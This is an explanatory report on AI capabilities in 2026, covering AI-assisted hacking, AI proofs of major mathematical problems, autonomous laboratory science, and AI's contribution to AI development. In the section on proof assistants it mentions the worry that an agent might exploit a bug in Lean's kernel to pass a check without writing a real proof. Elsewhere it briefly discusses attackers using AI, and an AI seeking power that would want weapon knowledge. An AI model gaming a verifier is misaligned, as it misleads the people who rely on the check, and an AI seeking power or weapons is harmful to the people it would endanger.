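The real harm from AI hacking has probably grown much more slowly than AI's scores on hacking tests. According to Martin, officials at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said in November 2026 that the surge in newly discovered flaws hadn't yet brought a matching rise in attacks that exploit them. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the agency judges that AI is unlikely to change what attackers want but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient.

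The NCSC dealt with 204 "nationally significant" incidents in the year to August 2025, up from 89 the year before, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2025). More than half of that year had passed before any model could complete one of AISI's expert tasks, so autonomous AI hacking can't explain much of the rise. If incidents had then grown as fast as AISI's time horizons, nearly sixfold a year, there would have been about 1,200 in the following year. Officials warning about AI would very likely have mentioned an increase that large, so it probably didn't happen.

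Some of the harm may be hidden. Australian agencies didn't notice the Medicare breach. OpenAI found it only in a later review of billions of agent runs, and emailed the Australian government 12 weeks after the break-in. Spies also want their thefts to stay secret, so AI-assisted espionage could have grown a lot without anyone else knowing. A similar rise in extortion would be harder to miss, because extortionists have to tell their victims what they have taken.

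Faster patching has probably prevented some attacks, but it can't explain much of the gap. Most of the intrusions Anthropic describes relied on familiar weaknesses such as stolen passwords, phishing and devices that nobody had updated, and fixing thousands of newly discovered flaws does little to stop such intrusions.

Restricted access to the strongest models is a better explanation. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its Fable or Mythos models, and the attackers in its report used weaker ones. One Russian-speaking criminal group attacked about thirty AI companies in four days to get a pre-release Claude model, but never got it. This protection is temporary, because open-weight models have been only months behind the strongest ones.

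Attackers may also need things that AI doesn't provide. Easier break-ins don't make stolen data more valuable, and criminals still have to find a buyer or get the victim to pay. States have fewer of these problems, but they already employed skilled hackers, so AI may help them less. States were behind about 75% of the more than 200 incidents affecting Britain's critical infrastructure that the NCSC handled in the year to May 2026, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* (2026).

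If restricted access is the main reason harm has been limited, harm should rise as open-weight models catch up, even if attackers gain no other resources. The NCSC warned in November of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents within months, and its press release *Cyber chief* (2026) predicts AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

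## Mathematics and the ability to do research

An AI agent that finds a previously unknown flaw in a program has done a small piece of research. Research has five parts: choosing a question, finding an approach, carrying it out, checking the result, and working out what it means. A biologist who wonders why a drug fails in some patients has to decide whether the question is worth two years' work, think of a possible cause, run the experiments, rule out mistakes, and work out whether the answer matters for other drugs. Few people are equally good at all five parts; a student, for example, may be able to carry out a plan that only the supervisor could have devised.

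A model's knowledge can be mistaken for research ability. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists Erdős's problems, pointed out that the model had only found solutions that were already published. The search was still useful, because Bloom hadn't known about them. Doing well in exams also differs from doing research, because the examiner has chosen the question and knows that it has an answer.

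Mathematics is a good test of whether a model can find an approach, carry it out and check it, because the work needs no laboratory and others can check a proof conclusively. It is a poor test of whether a model can choose questions, because people chose most of the famous ones long ago. It also gives little evidence of whether a model understands what an answer means.

### From olympiad medals to open problems

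In July 2024 two Google DeepMind systems solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. They scored 28 points out of 42, which is silver-medal standard and one point short of gold. People first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the systems spent up to three days on some of them, while the students had two sessions of four and a half hours. A year later, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of the six problems, working in ordinary language and within the students' time limit. About a tenth of the contestants also reached that gold-medal standard. A few students solved the problem that both models missed, so the models had not yet surpassed the best students in the contest.

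In November 2024, Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of math problems that can take specialists hours or days to solve. The best models at the time solved less than 2% of them, but GPT-6 Astra now solves nearly all of the hardest ones. However, a program checks only the final answer, usually a number, so a model can score well without being able to prove that its answers are right.

First Proof directly tested whether AI models could write proofs. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians published ten questions from their own research and kept their solutions encrypted for about a week, so no model could have seen the solutions in training. OpenAI thought about five of its model's ten answers were right, and most of the experts who read answers from Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia accepted six. However, the mathematicians already knew that each question had a proof and that it wasn't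 very long.

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured that the maximum number of pairs grows only slightly faster than n, but the model found arrangements with more pairs than the conjecture allows. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, calls this the first time a language model had resolved a somewhat famous problem.

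### Proof assistants

Mathematicians normally check a proof by reading it, which is slow and sometimes misses errors. A proof assistant is a program that checks every step. The most widely used is Lean, a programming language in which people or models write out definitions, theorems and proofs in full. To show that the sum of two even numbers is even, a person would write 2a + 2b = 2(a + b). A Lean proof also has to define "even" and justify taking out the common factor, though it can borrow much of this from Mathlib, a community-maintained library of mathematics. A small program called the kernel then accepts the proof only if each step follows from earlier ones.

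Lean can't check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. If someone defined an even number as one divisible by 1, every whole number would be even, and the theorem would be true but worthless. People therefore have to check the definitions and the statement, but not the proof.

The kernel may also have bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short spike in 2026 in the number of bugs people found with AI's help in Lean's kernel and similar programs. Some mathematicians feared that an agent might exploit such a bug instead of writing a real proof. Breitner hadn't seen an agent try this without being asked, but he built a checker with a proof of its correctness.

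AI agents have become very fast at translating existing proofs into Lean. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles completed the first proof in the 1990s. In 2024 the mathematician Kevin Buzzard began a project, funded for five years, to put most of a proof into Lean. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) reports that dozens of agents, directed by one researcher, wrote the first complete Lean proof in 11 days.

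The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of every finite system of symmetries. Its human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how dozens of agents, directed by the company's staff, produced a computer-checked version in 24 days. That is about 625 pages a day, far faster than any human team has worked. The agents also found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. People had already worked out the main ideas, so the agents mostly showed that they could fill in details and check them.

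### The autumn of 2026

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. OpenAI's model proved that a smooth flow can break down in finite time, which mathematicians call blowup.

People had done much of the groundwork. Hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had posted about progress that he and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had made on related problems. *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (Computational Complexity, 2026) reports that they were building on a programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had started. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) describes the debate that followed over how to divide the credit between people and machines.

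OpenAI published a Lean proof as well as a written one. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that a later paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen shows that the two don't correspond. The Lean proof establishes the theorem, but it doesn't verify a written argument that takes a different route. In November, Alpöge and Buckmaster used AI to prove blowup for a fluid with no outside force, which Williams describes as a stronger result than OpenAI's.

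OpenAI published two more major results that autumn. In October its AI proved that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Physicists had used the theory for decades without such a proof. This is half of another Millennium problem, and the other half, the mass gap, was still open in late November. OpenAI released the proof in computer-checked form, and five outside experts then accepted it. In their report, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues say that OpenAI hadn't properly credited the earlier human work the proof relies on.

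The other result concerns the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal such as a sound recording into its frequencies. The standard method takes about n log n steps for n measurements. In October OpenAI published AI-generated algorithms that need very slightly fewer steps, both for the Fourier transform and for multiplying whole numbers. Experts had widely believed that n log n was the best possible for both. In November OpenAI showed that the fewest steps possible for the Fourier transform, in the standard theoretical model, is about n√(log n). Maier's *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims...* (2026) reports that this result also has a Lean proof. For a million measurements, log n (in base 2) is about 20 and its square root is about 4.5, so the number of steps would fall from roughly 20 million to 4.5 million. But this ignores constant factors, which could easily cancel out the reduction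 on a real computer.

### 372 results from 4,000 problems

The October algorithms were part of a release of 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which OpenAI posted on 6 October. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the papers into 372 groups, each containing a solution or some progress. Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that most came from a single prompt to a single agent. In those cases, people chose the problem but did not help solve it.

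About 45% of the 722 AI math papers OpenAI released came with Lean proofs, leaving roughly 400 without one. OpenAI warned that results without Lean proofs may contain mistakes (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*). The next day it withdrew three papers because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch.

The model made progress on 372 of about 4,000 problems, or roughly 9%. Some of these results are only partial, so the share it solved completely is smaller.

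The volume of results in the release was superhuman, however. If a good mathematician produces two comparable results a year, the release would represent 186 years of work. The average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. If failed attempts took as long, the whole project took about 12,000 hours, or 32 hours per success, and many copies of a model can work at once.

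A success rate of 9% isn't low by human standards either. These were open problems, so everyone who had tried them had failed, although many had probably attracted little attention. A group of mathematicians given three hours for each of the 4,000 would presumably solve far fewer, though nobody has tested this.

More attempts might not raise the rate much. If every attempt had an independent 9.3% chance of success, ten attempts at a problem would succeed at least once 62% of the time:

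1 − (1 − 0.093)¹⁰ ≈ 0.62

But some problems are far harder for the model than others, and ten attempts at one beyond its ability would probably all fail. Low reliability matters little to someone who can use any success, such as a hacker looking for any flaw that gives access to a system, but it matters a lot to someone who needs to break one particular cipher.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. It concerns the zeta function,

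ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

which mathematicians extend to complex numbers for which this sum has no finite value. The function is zero at the negative even numbers. The hypothesis says that all its other zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2.

These zeros control how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Let π(x) be the number of primes up to x, and li(x) a standard estimate of it. In 1976 Lowell Schoenfeld showed that if the hypothesis is true, then for every x above 2,657

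|π(x) − li(x)| < √x · ln(x) / 8π

where the π on the right is the ordinary 3.14159. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the formula guarantees that the estimate is off by less than 1.1 million. The actual error is 38,263. Computers had confirmed many such cases, but only a proof could cover every x.

Progress was very fast. Anthropic reported that in August 2026 a research version of Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but improved a related bound. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* said at the time that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution. By October OpenAI had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that keeps the zeros a fixed distance from the line where the real part is 1. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts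 have worked through the proof.

On 20 November Alpöge released a proof, which he had found with Claude, of the full hypothesis and a generalisation of it. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. According to Torres, Alpöge published no written version because the drafts ran to more than 250,000 pages.

In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Alpöge on how he and Claude divided the work. Alpöge had the idea of combining two techniques that worked in a simpler setting, and steered Claude towards the corresponding situation for the real problem. Claude then made dozens of suggestions that astonished him, and "far outpaced me near the finish line". His timeline runs for less than six weeks, from an OpenAI result of 6 October to 16 November. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* (2026), this result, unlike other recent AI results, seems to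 have required the expertise of the person guiding it.

Claude's failure in August only weakly supports that view. Alpöge's guidance could explain why the later attempt succeeded, but so could a better model, more computing power or the ideas OpenAI published in between. Distinguishing these explanations would require the same model to try again without an expert, with access to the same published ideas but not to the proof.

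The checking was unusually thorough. Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis, which Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described more than a year earlier in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, so no one could have adjusted the statement to suit the proof. Within a day, dozens of people had compiled the code, and two independent tools had confirmed that it proves exactly the statement in Mathlib, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Several checkers written in different programming languages, including Breitner's, accepted the proof.

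That same day, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. A human expert had been reading it for months. Torres reports that within about eight hours, people using AI models had told Vakil about problems in it. AI can evidently help people check ordinary written proofs as well as proofs in Lean.

### From mathematics to research in general

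If AI can do this in mathematics, it may soon do the same in other fields. The argument has five premises.

1. AI can prove theorems that the best mathematicians had tried and failed to prove.
2. To do this, it had to find new approaches as well as carry out known ones.
3. The methods that gave it this skill will work wherever results can be tested.
4. A large share of valuable research produces results that can be tested.
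5. People or later models can supply the rest, such as choosing questions.

If all five claims are true, AI will be better than the best people at most kinds of research. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about AI risk, relies mainly on the claim about testing. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that the methods should make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test", including improving AI.

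AI has now proved theorems that had defeated the best mathematicians. Since November, it has been harder to argue that companies reported whichever famous problems turned out to be easy for AI, because people had named the Riemann hypothesis for decades as a test of very advanced AI.

It is less clear whether AI found new approaches, because much of the work built on published ideas, though human mathematicians also build on earlier work. The mathematician Tim Gowers noted that OpenAI's model had used highly non-trivial human mathematics to disprove Erdős's conjecture, but still thought no human should get credit for the solution. Other experts could have read the same papers, so combining the ideas was a real discovery.

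Human guidance is a better reason to doubt that AI can do mathematical research alone. An elliptic curve is a kind of equation, and its rank measures how plentiful its rational solutions are. Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the record rank from at least 29 to at least 32, but people led the searches and used a technique that Noam Elkies had pioneered in 2006. Quanta Magazine's article on the race presents it as a sign of AI's current limits. About half of new mathematics papers now disclose some use of AI, according to *Transformation*, so it is normal for people and AI to work together. The October release shows that models can often solve a problem alone once someone has posed it, but nobody knows whether they could do so for the deepest results.

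The weakest premise is that enough valuable research can be tested. Lean checks most proofs quickly and almost for free, so a model can learn from millions of attempts and its users can ignore the failures. If an AI's ideas for new drugs also worked 9% of the time, but each took six months and £100,000 to test, one success would cost about £1.1 million on average. It would also take more than five years if a laboratory tested the ideas one at a time, so the same ability would be worth far less than in mathematics. In subjects like history or political strategy, there may be no clear test.

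AI could help by predicting which experiments are worth running, but this judgment is harder to train because the feedback is slow. Williams suggests that the intelligence needed to solve the Riemann hypothesis may not extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and coding, so a model that solves the hardest problems in mathematics might still struggle to plan a wedding.

Every science has a backlog of questions that experts agree are important, so an AI that could answer them would be enormously powerful even if it never came up with a question itself. An AI trying to gain power would also have little need to come up with new questions, because it would mostly need answers to obvious practical ones, such as how to make a better weapon.

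Philosophers have also objected that these proofs don't give people understanding. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof must be intelligible and give people insight. In September, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) raised a related worry, that an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem could spoil it as a source of further advances. Of the three AI-assisted results he listed in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he ranked the Riemann proof as the one people had digested least.

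This is a serious loss for mathematics, but it barely weakens the argument about ability. A new drug would work whether or not anyone understood how the AI had found it. Lack of understanding does make the proofs themselves less useful. Mathematicians had assumed for decades that the Riemann hypothesis was true, so much of a proof's value lies in its ideas. The theorems bring their owners prestige but very little power. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) explains that the proof gives no way to break the RSA encryption that protects many websites. A proof about Navier–Stokes wouldn't radically change weather forecasting either, according to Tao.

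Forecasters expected these results to come much later than they did. According to Williams, Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050, and superforecasters gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026. A week before the announcement, the Metaculus forecast was still 2035. These errors are a good reason to distrust confident claims that some other part of research will take AI decades.

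The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel began to expect superintelligence sooner even before the Riemann proof. Earlier in 2026 he would have said it was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on 13 November, he predicted that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because of its progress in mathematics. His forecast for AI research is easier to defend because many experiments there run entirely on computers and produce a score, while his broader forecast requires AI to make the same progress in fields where a test can take years.

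## Experimental science by AI agents

Autonomous empirical science is experimental research done without people. It repeats four steps: forming a hypothesis, running an experiment, measuring the result, and revising the hypothesis. Unlike a mathematical proof, which a computer can check in minutes, a hypothesis that a new catalyst works has to be tested by making the catalyst and trying it.

One way to grade a system's autonomy is to count how many of these steps it completes by itself. Revision includes analysing the results and deciding what to try next. The count excludes setting the overall goal, because people set it for every system below, and it also excludes restocking supplies.

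| System | Task | Steps completed alone | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI co-scientist (Google) | Proposing ideas in biomedicine | 1 | Chose which ideas to test, ran the experiments, interpreted them |
| Robin (FutureHouse) | Finding a drug for an eye disease | 2 | All the laboratory work |
| Kosmos (Edison Scientific) | Analysing existing data | 2 | Collected the data beforehand |
| AI Scientist (Sakana AI) | Machine-learning research | 4 | Chose which papers to submit |
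| A-Lab (Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory) | Making new materials | 4 | Chose the target materials |
| GPT-5 with Ginkgo Bioworks | Making a protein more cheaply | 3 | Handled chemicals, improved procedures |
| Claude, protein design | Designing proteins that stick to a target | 1 | Made and tested the designs |
| Claude, enzyme search | Searching DNA databases | 2 | Directed the follow-up, did the laboratory tests |

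A high score doesn't mean the science is good. Sakana's system scores 4 partly because its experiments run entirely on computers and so need no physical lab work.

### Ideas, data and papers

Google introduced its AI co-scientist in February 2025. The system uses agents running on Gemini to propose hypotheses, criticise them and compare them in a tournament, then rewrites the winners. José Penadés of Imperial College London asked it how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. In two days it proposed the answer that his team had spent about a decade reaching and had not yet published. But New Scientist reported that the system had been working with a 2023 paper by the same team that contained an important part of the answer, so its contribution was useful but not equivalent to ten years of research.

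Three months later, the nonprofit FutureHouse announced Robin, a system of AI agents. The agents read the literature on dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness, and suggested drugs that might help cells in the eye clear away debris. People tested the drugs on cells in dishes, and Robin analysed the results and suggested a second round of tests. It settled on ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma. Researchers had studied the same family of drugs in these cells before, and much more testing would be needed to show that ripasudil can treat the disease.

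Kosmos, from FutureHouse's spin-off Edison Scientific, analyzes data that people have already collected. In a run of up to 12 hours, it reads about 1,500 papers and writes about 42,000 lines of code. Scientists who worked with it estimated that one long run did work that would have taken them about six months. Edison had scientists check 102 statements from Kosmos's reports. They judged 79% accurate overall, but only 58% of those that combined several findings into an interpretation. If a conclusion depended on five statements, each with an independent 79% chance of being right, all five would be right only about 31% of the time. A scientist would therefore have to check much of the work before relying on it.

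Some errors are easy to fix with an ordinary program, but no such program can determine whether an interpretation is right. In a test Anthropic describes, agents from several developers had to retrieve genetic sequences from a virus database. Even the strongest models weren't accurate enough to build a reliable dataset, but accuracy rose to nearly 100% when a researcher gave them an ordinary program for retrieving the sequences.

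Sakana's AI Scientist goes from an idea to a finished paper. In 2025 its second version wrote three papers for a workshop at a machine-learning conference, and reviewers accepted one. Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) tested the first version independently and found that coding errors stopped 5 of its 12 experiments and that it described well-known techniques as new. The papers cost $6 to $15 each, so a system like this could produce thousands, and someone would have to sort through them to find the good ones.

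All these results come from models that companies have since replaced several times, so the error rates are probably out of date. Telling a new result from an old one has remained difficult.

### Robotic laboratories

Robots can carry out the physical steps that these systems leave to people. In 2023 the A-Lab in Berkeley ran for 17 days, mixing and heating powders and using X-rays to identify the products. Its operators reported that it had made 41 of 58 target materials. Chemists led by Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop re-examined the X-ray data and concluded in 2024 that the laboratory hadn't made any new materials. The automatic analysis had often misidentified known compounds as new ones. An autonomous laboratory can repeat an error like this for weeks because nobody is looking at the results.

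OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported a more convincing result in February 2026. GPT-5 designed experiments to make a protein without living cells, Ginkgo's robots ran them, and the model used the results to plan the next round. Over six rounds, they tested more than 36,000 mixtures of ingredients. The cost of a gram of protein fell by about 40%, from the previous best of $698 to $422. The protein was easy to measure, though, because it glows. OpenAI and Ginkgo also tested only one protein, so the recipe may not work as well for others.

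Most experiments are harder to automate than this one. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that automated laboratories mostly handle some kinds of chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder to automate. Automated laboratories can also be too expensive for most research groups.

### Designing proteins

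The best laboratory evidence about newer models comes from Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026). Many medicines work by sticking to a particular protein in the body. Anthropic asked Claude to design small proteins that would each stick to one of 15 target proteins, a job that can take a specialist weeks or months per target. Claude chose where on each target the designed protein should attach, ran publicly available design software, and selected the candidates. Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, then made and tested 1,320 designs.

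In total, 354 designs worked, covering 14 of the 15 targets. Claude Mythos Preview did best when it worked on one target at a time, and 35% of those designs worked, compared with 10 to 15% in a typical project. At that rate, a laboratory would need to make about 29 designs to get ten that worked, instead of 67 to 100. On one target from an earlier public contest, 40% of Claude's designs worked, compared with 3.7% of the contest entries, and Claude's top-ranked design beat the winning entry.

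Claude had up to 2,500 hours on an advanced chip for each target, probably more than many of the contest's entrants had. All 90 of its designs for one target, a smooth and flexible bacterial protein, failed. Adaptyv Bio's description of Claude as at least expert-level at operating protein design tools is fair. Other researchers had built the tools, and Claude didn't get to revise its designs after the laboratory tests.

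### A CRISPR-like system in viruses

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced a result from a much more open-ended task. Scientists first noticed CRISPR, a bacterial defence against viruses, as an odd pattern of repeated DNA, and later turned it into a tool for editing genes. Anthropic had set up a biology group that spring to look for similar oddities.

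*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes how a group told agents running Claude Mythos 5 to search a database of 1.9 billion clusters of related proteins for new systems involving reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. One agent planned and carried out each task, another reviewed it, and agents could open new tasks as they went. In 21.5 hours, 949 agent sessions went through about 200,000 clusters of these enzymes and produced 19 reports for people to read.

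One agent noticed a repeating pattern in the raw DNA beside the gene for an unusual enzyme. It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature before reporting the find. The repeats are part of a system that Anthropic named ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases, which occurs in viruses that infect bacteria. The system consists of the enzyme, a neighbouring gene, and between 3 and 21 evenly spaced copies of a stretch of DNA.

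People did the laboratory work and found that the repeats produce a set of distinct short RNA molecules. In data that other researchers had already published, these molecules made up as much as 8% of one virus's RNA 15 minutes after infection. The virus therefore probably uses the repeats for something. But nobody knows what ART does, and Anthropic hasn't shown that the enzyme is active or that ART can edit genes.

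Within days Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, objected that his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) reports that Mestre's team had known about the repeats for more than a year but hadn't published anything. They had also shared unpublished work with Claude while using it to write code and draft papers, and Mestre worried that Anthropic had trained later models on that work.

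Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that it hadn't trained Claude on any user transcripts, and that its biology team couldn't see them. Mestre later said the two results were "essentially the same finding", according to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026). He didn't accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work, and thought it more likely that the search had involved more human guidance than the company suggested. Outsiders can't compare the two findings until his team publishes.

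### What counts as a discovery by an AI

Much of this dispute is about credit, which matters a great deal to Mestre's career but less to what AI can do. If Claude found the pattern without having seen his work, the search is as good evidence of its ability as it would be if nobody had found the pattern before. If his unpublished analysis influenced the model, the search is mostly evidence of recall. Claude more likely found the pattern independently, because Anthropic's denial is specific and no one has produced evidence against it.

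How much people contributed varied by stage. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic's technical report says the search ran without human intervention, and then the scientists directed the analysis while Claude wrote and ran the code. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin told CNN that such systems are good at grunt work when experts direct them. He noted that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists. Their expertise probably helped them choose a promising family of enzymes and recognise which of the 19 reports were worth testing in the laboratory. It can't explain how an agent noticed the repeats, unless the brief contained more hints than Anthropic has described.

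Other biologists questioned whether the find was important enough to be called a discovery. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, reports the biologist Lucas Harrington's view that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is what the system does. The history of CRISPR supports him. Researchers noticed its repeats in 1987 but did not show that they help bacteria resist viruses until 2007, and they turned the system into an editing tool in 2012.

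But noticing the pattern was a necessary part of discovering CRISPR, and biologists would normally credit a student who found a new pattern. A reasonable standard is that an AI has made a discovery if it finds something true that isn't in the published literature, and nobody told it where to look or what to look for. Based on what Anthropic has reported, Claude has discovered a pattern, but not a mechanism, in a family of enzymes that people had chosen.

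One success is also weak evidence of how reliable the method is. Knowing how many of the other 18 reports describe something real would help. A stricter test would use a model trained on nothing later than, say, 2015, give agents only the data and papers available by then, and count how many later-discovered systems they find.

### Novices in a real laboratory

AI could also affect experimental science by making unskilled people more capable. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to use only the internet and half to use the internet and the best AI models of mid-2025, with some safety filters turned off. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble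 building a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them how to use the equipment or told them which materials they needed.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 with internet access but no AI (6.6%). So few people succeeded that the trial could have detected only a large effect. The AI group would have needed about 13 successes for the difference to be statistically significant.

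The results on individual tasks were slightly more favourable. With AI, 69% of people kept human cells alive and growing, compared with 55% without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. People with AI also got further through almost every procedure. Combining the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. In the hacking trial that RAND ran for the UK's AI Security Institute, AI also seemed to help novices get started more than it helped them finish.

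The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and chemicals for molecular cloning, in which a scientist joins pieces of DNA and copies them inside cells. Participants with AI therefore ordered materials sooner but were no more likely to order the right ones. Better models could fix that. Expert reviewers already rated cloning instructions from Biomni, a Stanford research agent, at about 4.5 out of 5, as good as those of human experts, according to *A Research Agent for All Biology*. (Biomni would score 1 on the scale above, because it planned the work and a laboratory carried it out.)

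Both groups in the trial found YouTube more helpful than any other resource, including any of the models, presumably because it is easier to learn how to hold a pipette from a video than from a description. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 chatbots couldn't turn most novices into competent virologists in eight weeks, but weak evidence about today's models. It also doesn't measure how much AI helps people who already have the manual skills.

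### What working scientists report

Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the US and UK. Nearly half used AI every day, and on average they estimated that it saved them almost seven hours a week, most of which they spent on more research. About 41% had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, while about 25% had a shrinking one. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research, such as running experiments or collecting data.

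Hall notes that the study recruited participants through online panels, which may have attracted heavy users of AI. People are also poor judges of how long a task would have taken them without AI, so the seven-hour figure is rough. The growing backlog is harder to dismiss, because it is what one would expect if AI produced ideas faster than laboratories could test them.

Among scientists who save time with AI, 46% spend more than a quarter of the time saved checking its output. Usage records also suggest that scientists haven't handed whole projects over to AI. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analyzes more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages. When scientists were developing a specific research question, they usually supplied the idea and asked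 the model to improve or assess it.

### What slows the loop

Suppose a one-year project consists of three months of reading, planning and writing and nine months of laboratory work. If AI reduced the first part to a day, the project would still take about nine months, making it a third faster. Even a more intelligent AI could speed it up further only by shortening the laboratory work.

Some of that time is spent waiting in a queue. Anthropic reported in August that it gave Claude Opus 5 the raw data from a laboratory's routine check on a chemical, and Claude returned the analysis in 23 minutes. The laboratory's own report arrived four days after the first measurement, mainly because its chemists analyse samples one at a time and other work comes up. AI can eliminate delays like this, but the instruments still need a few minutes.

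Physical processes are harder to speed up. Cells take about a day to divide, and a study of ageing in mice can take years. Better reasoning can't shorten these times, but it can reduce the number of rounds of experiments. If each round takes three weeks, a scientist who needs ten rounds will take 30 weeks, while an AI that chooses its experiments well enough to need only three will take nine. Sometimes a simulation can replace a round, as protein design software already does, but building an accurate simulation usually requires a lot of experimental data.

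Noise limits how much anyone can learn from each round. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups, at the usual standard of statistical significance, a researcher needs roughly

n = 16 × (σ/δ)²

subjects in each group, where δ is the true difference and σ is how much individuals typically vary. If the difference is half of σ, the experiment needs 64 subjects per group, and if it is a quarter of σ, it needs 256. An AI can't reason its way around this formula. It can find a treatment with a larger effect or a measurement that varies less, and doubling the effect cuts the number of subjects to a quarter.

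Money does more than intelligence to improve a laboratory's equipment and manual skill. A good model can help a laboratory make better use of the robots it has, and could coach a novice wearing a headset camera, but someone still has to buy the robots or practise the technique. Over a longer period, better reasoning may help engineers design cheaper and more dexterous machines.

Trials on people are the slowest step. A new drug usually spends six years or more in them, because patients have to enrol and take the drug, and doctors then have to wait to see its benefits and harms. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials are never approved. If AI could predict failures well enough that half the drugs entering trials succeeded, companies would need to test about two drugs for each approval instead of ten. Each successful drug would still spend years in trials unless regulators accepted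 earlier signs of benefit.

Someone using science to gain power could avoid part of this delay, because a weapon doesn't need a medicines regulator's approval and its makers may not care about side effects. They would still need materials, working equipment and enough tests to know that the weapon works. The AI systems that have done the most in laboratories so far have relied on people for at least some of these.

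## Contribution to AI development

AI research avoids most of the delays that slow laboratory science, so better models could help build their successors. Companies and outside evaluators have tried to measure how far this has gone, but people discussing the results often mix up four quantities.

| Quantity | Meaning | Latest figure for Anthropic | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of code written by AI | How much of the company's new code a model wrote | Over 90% (September 2026) | The company's securities filing |
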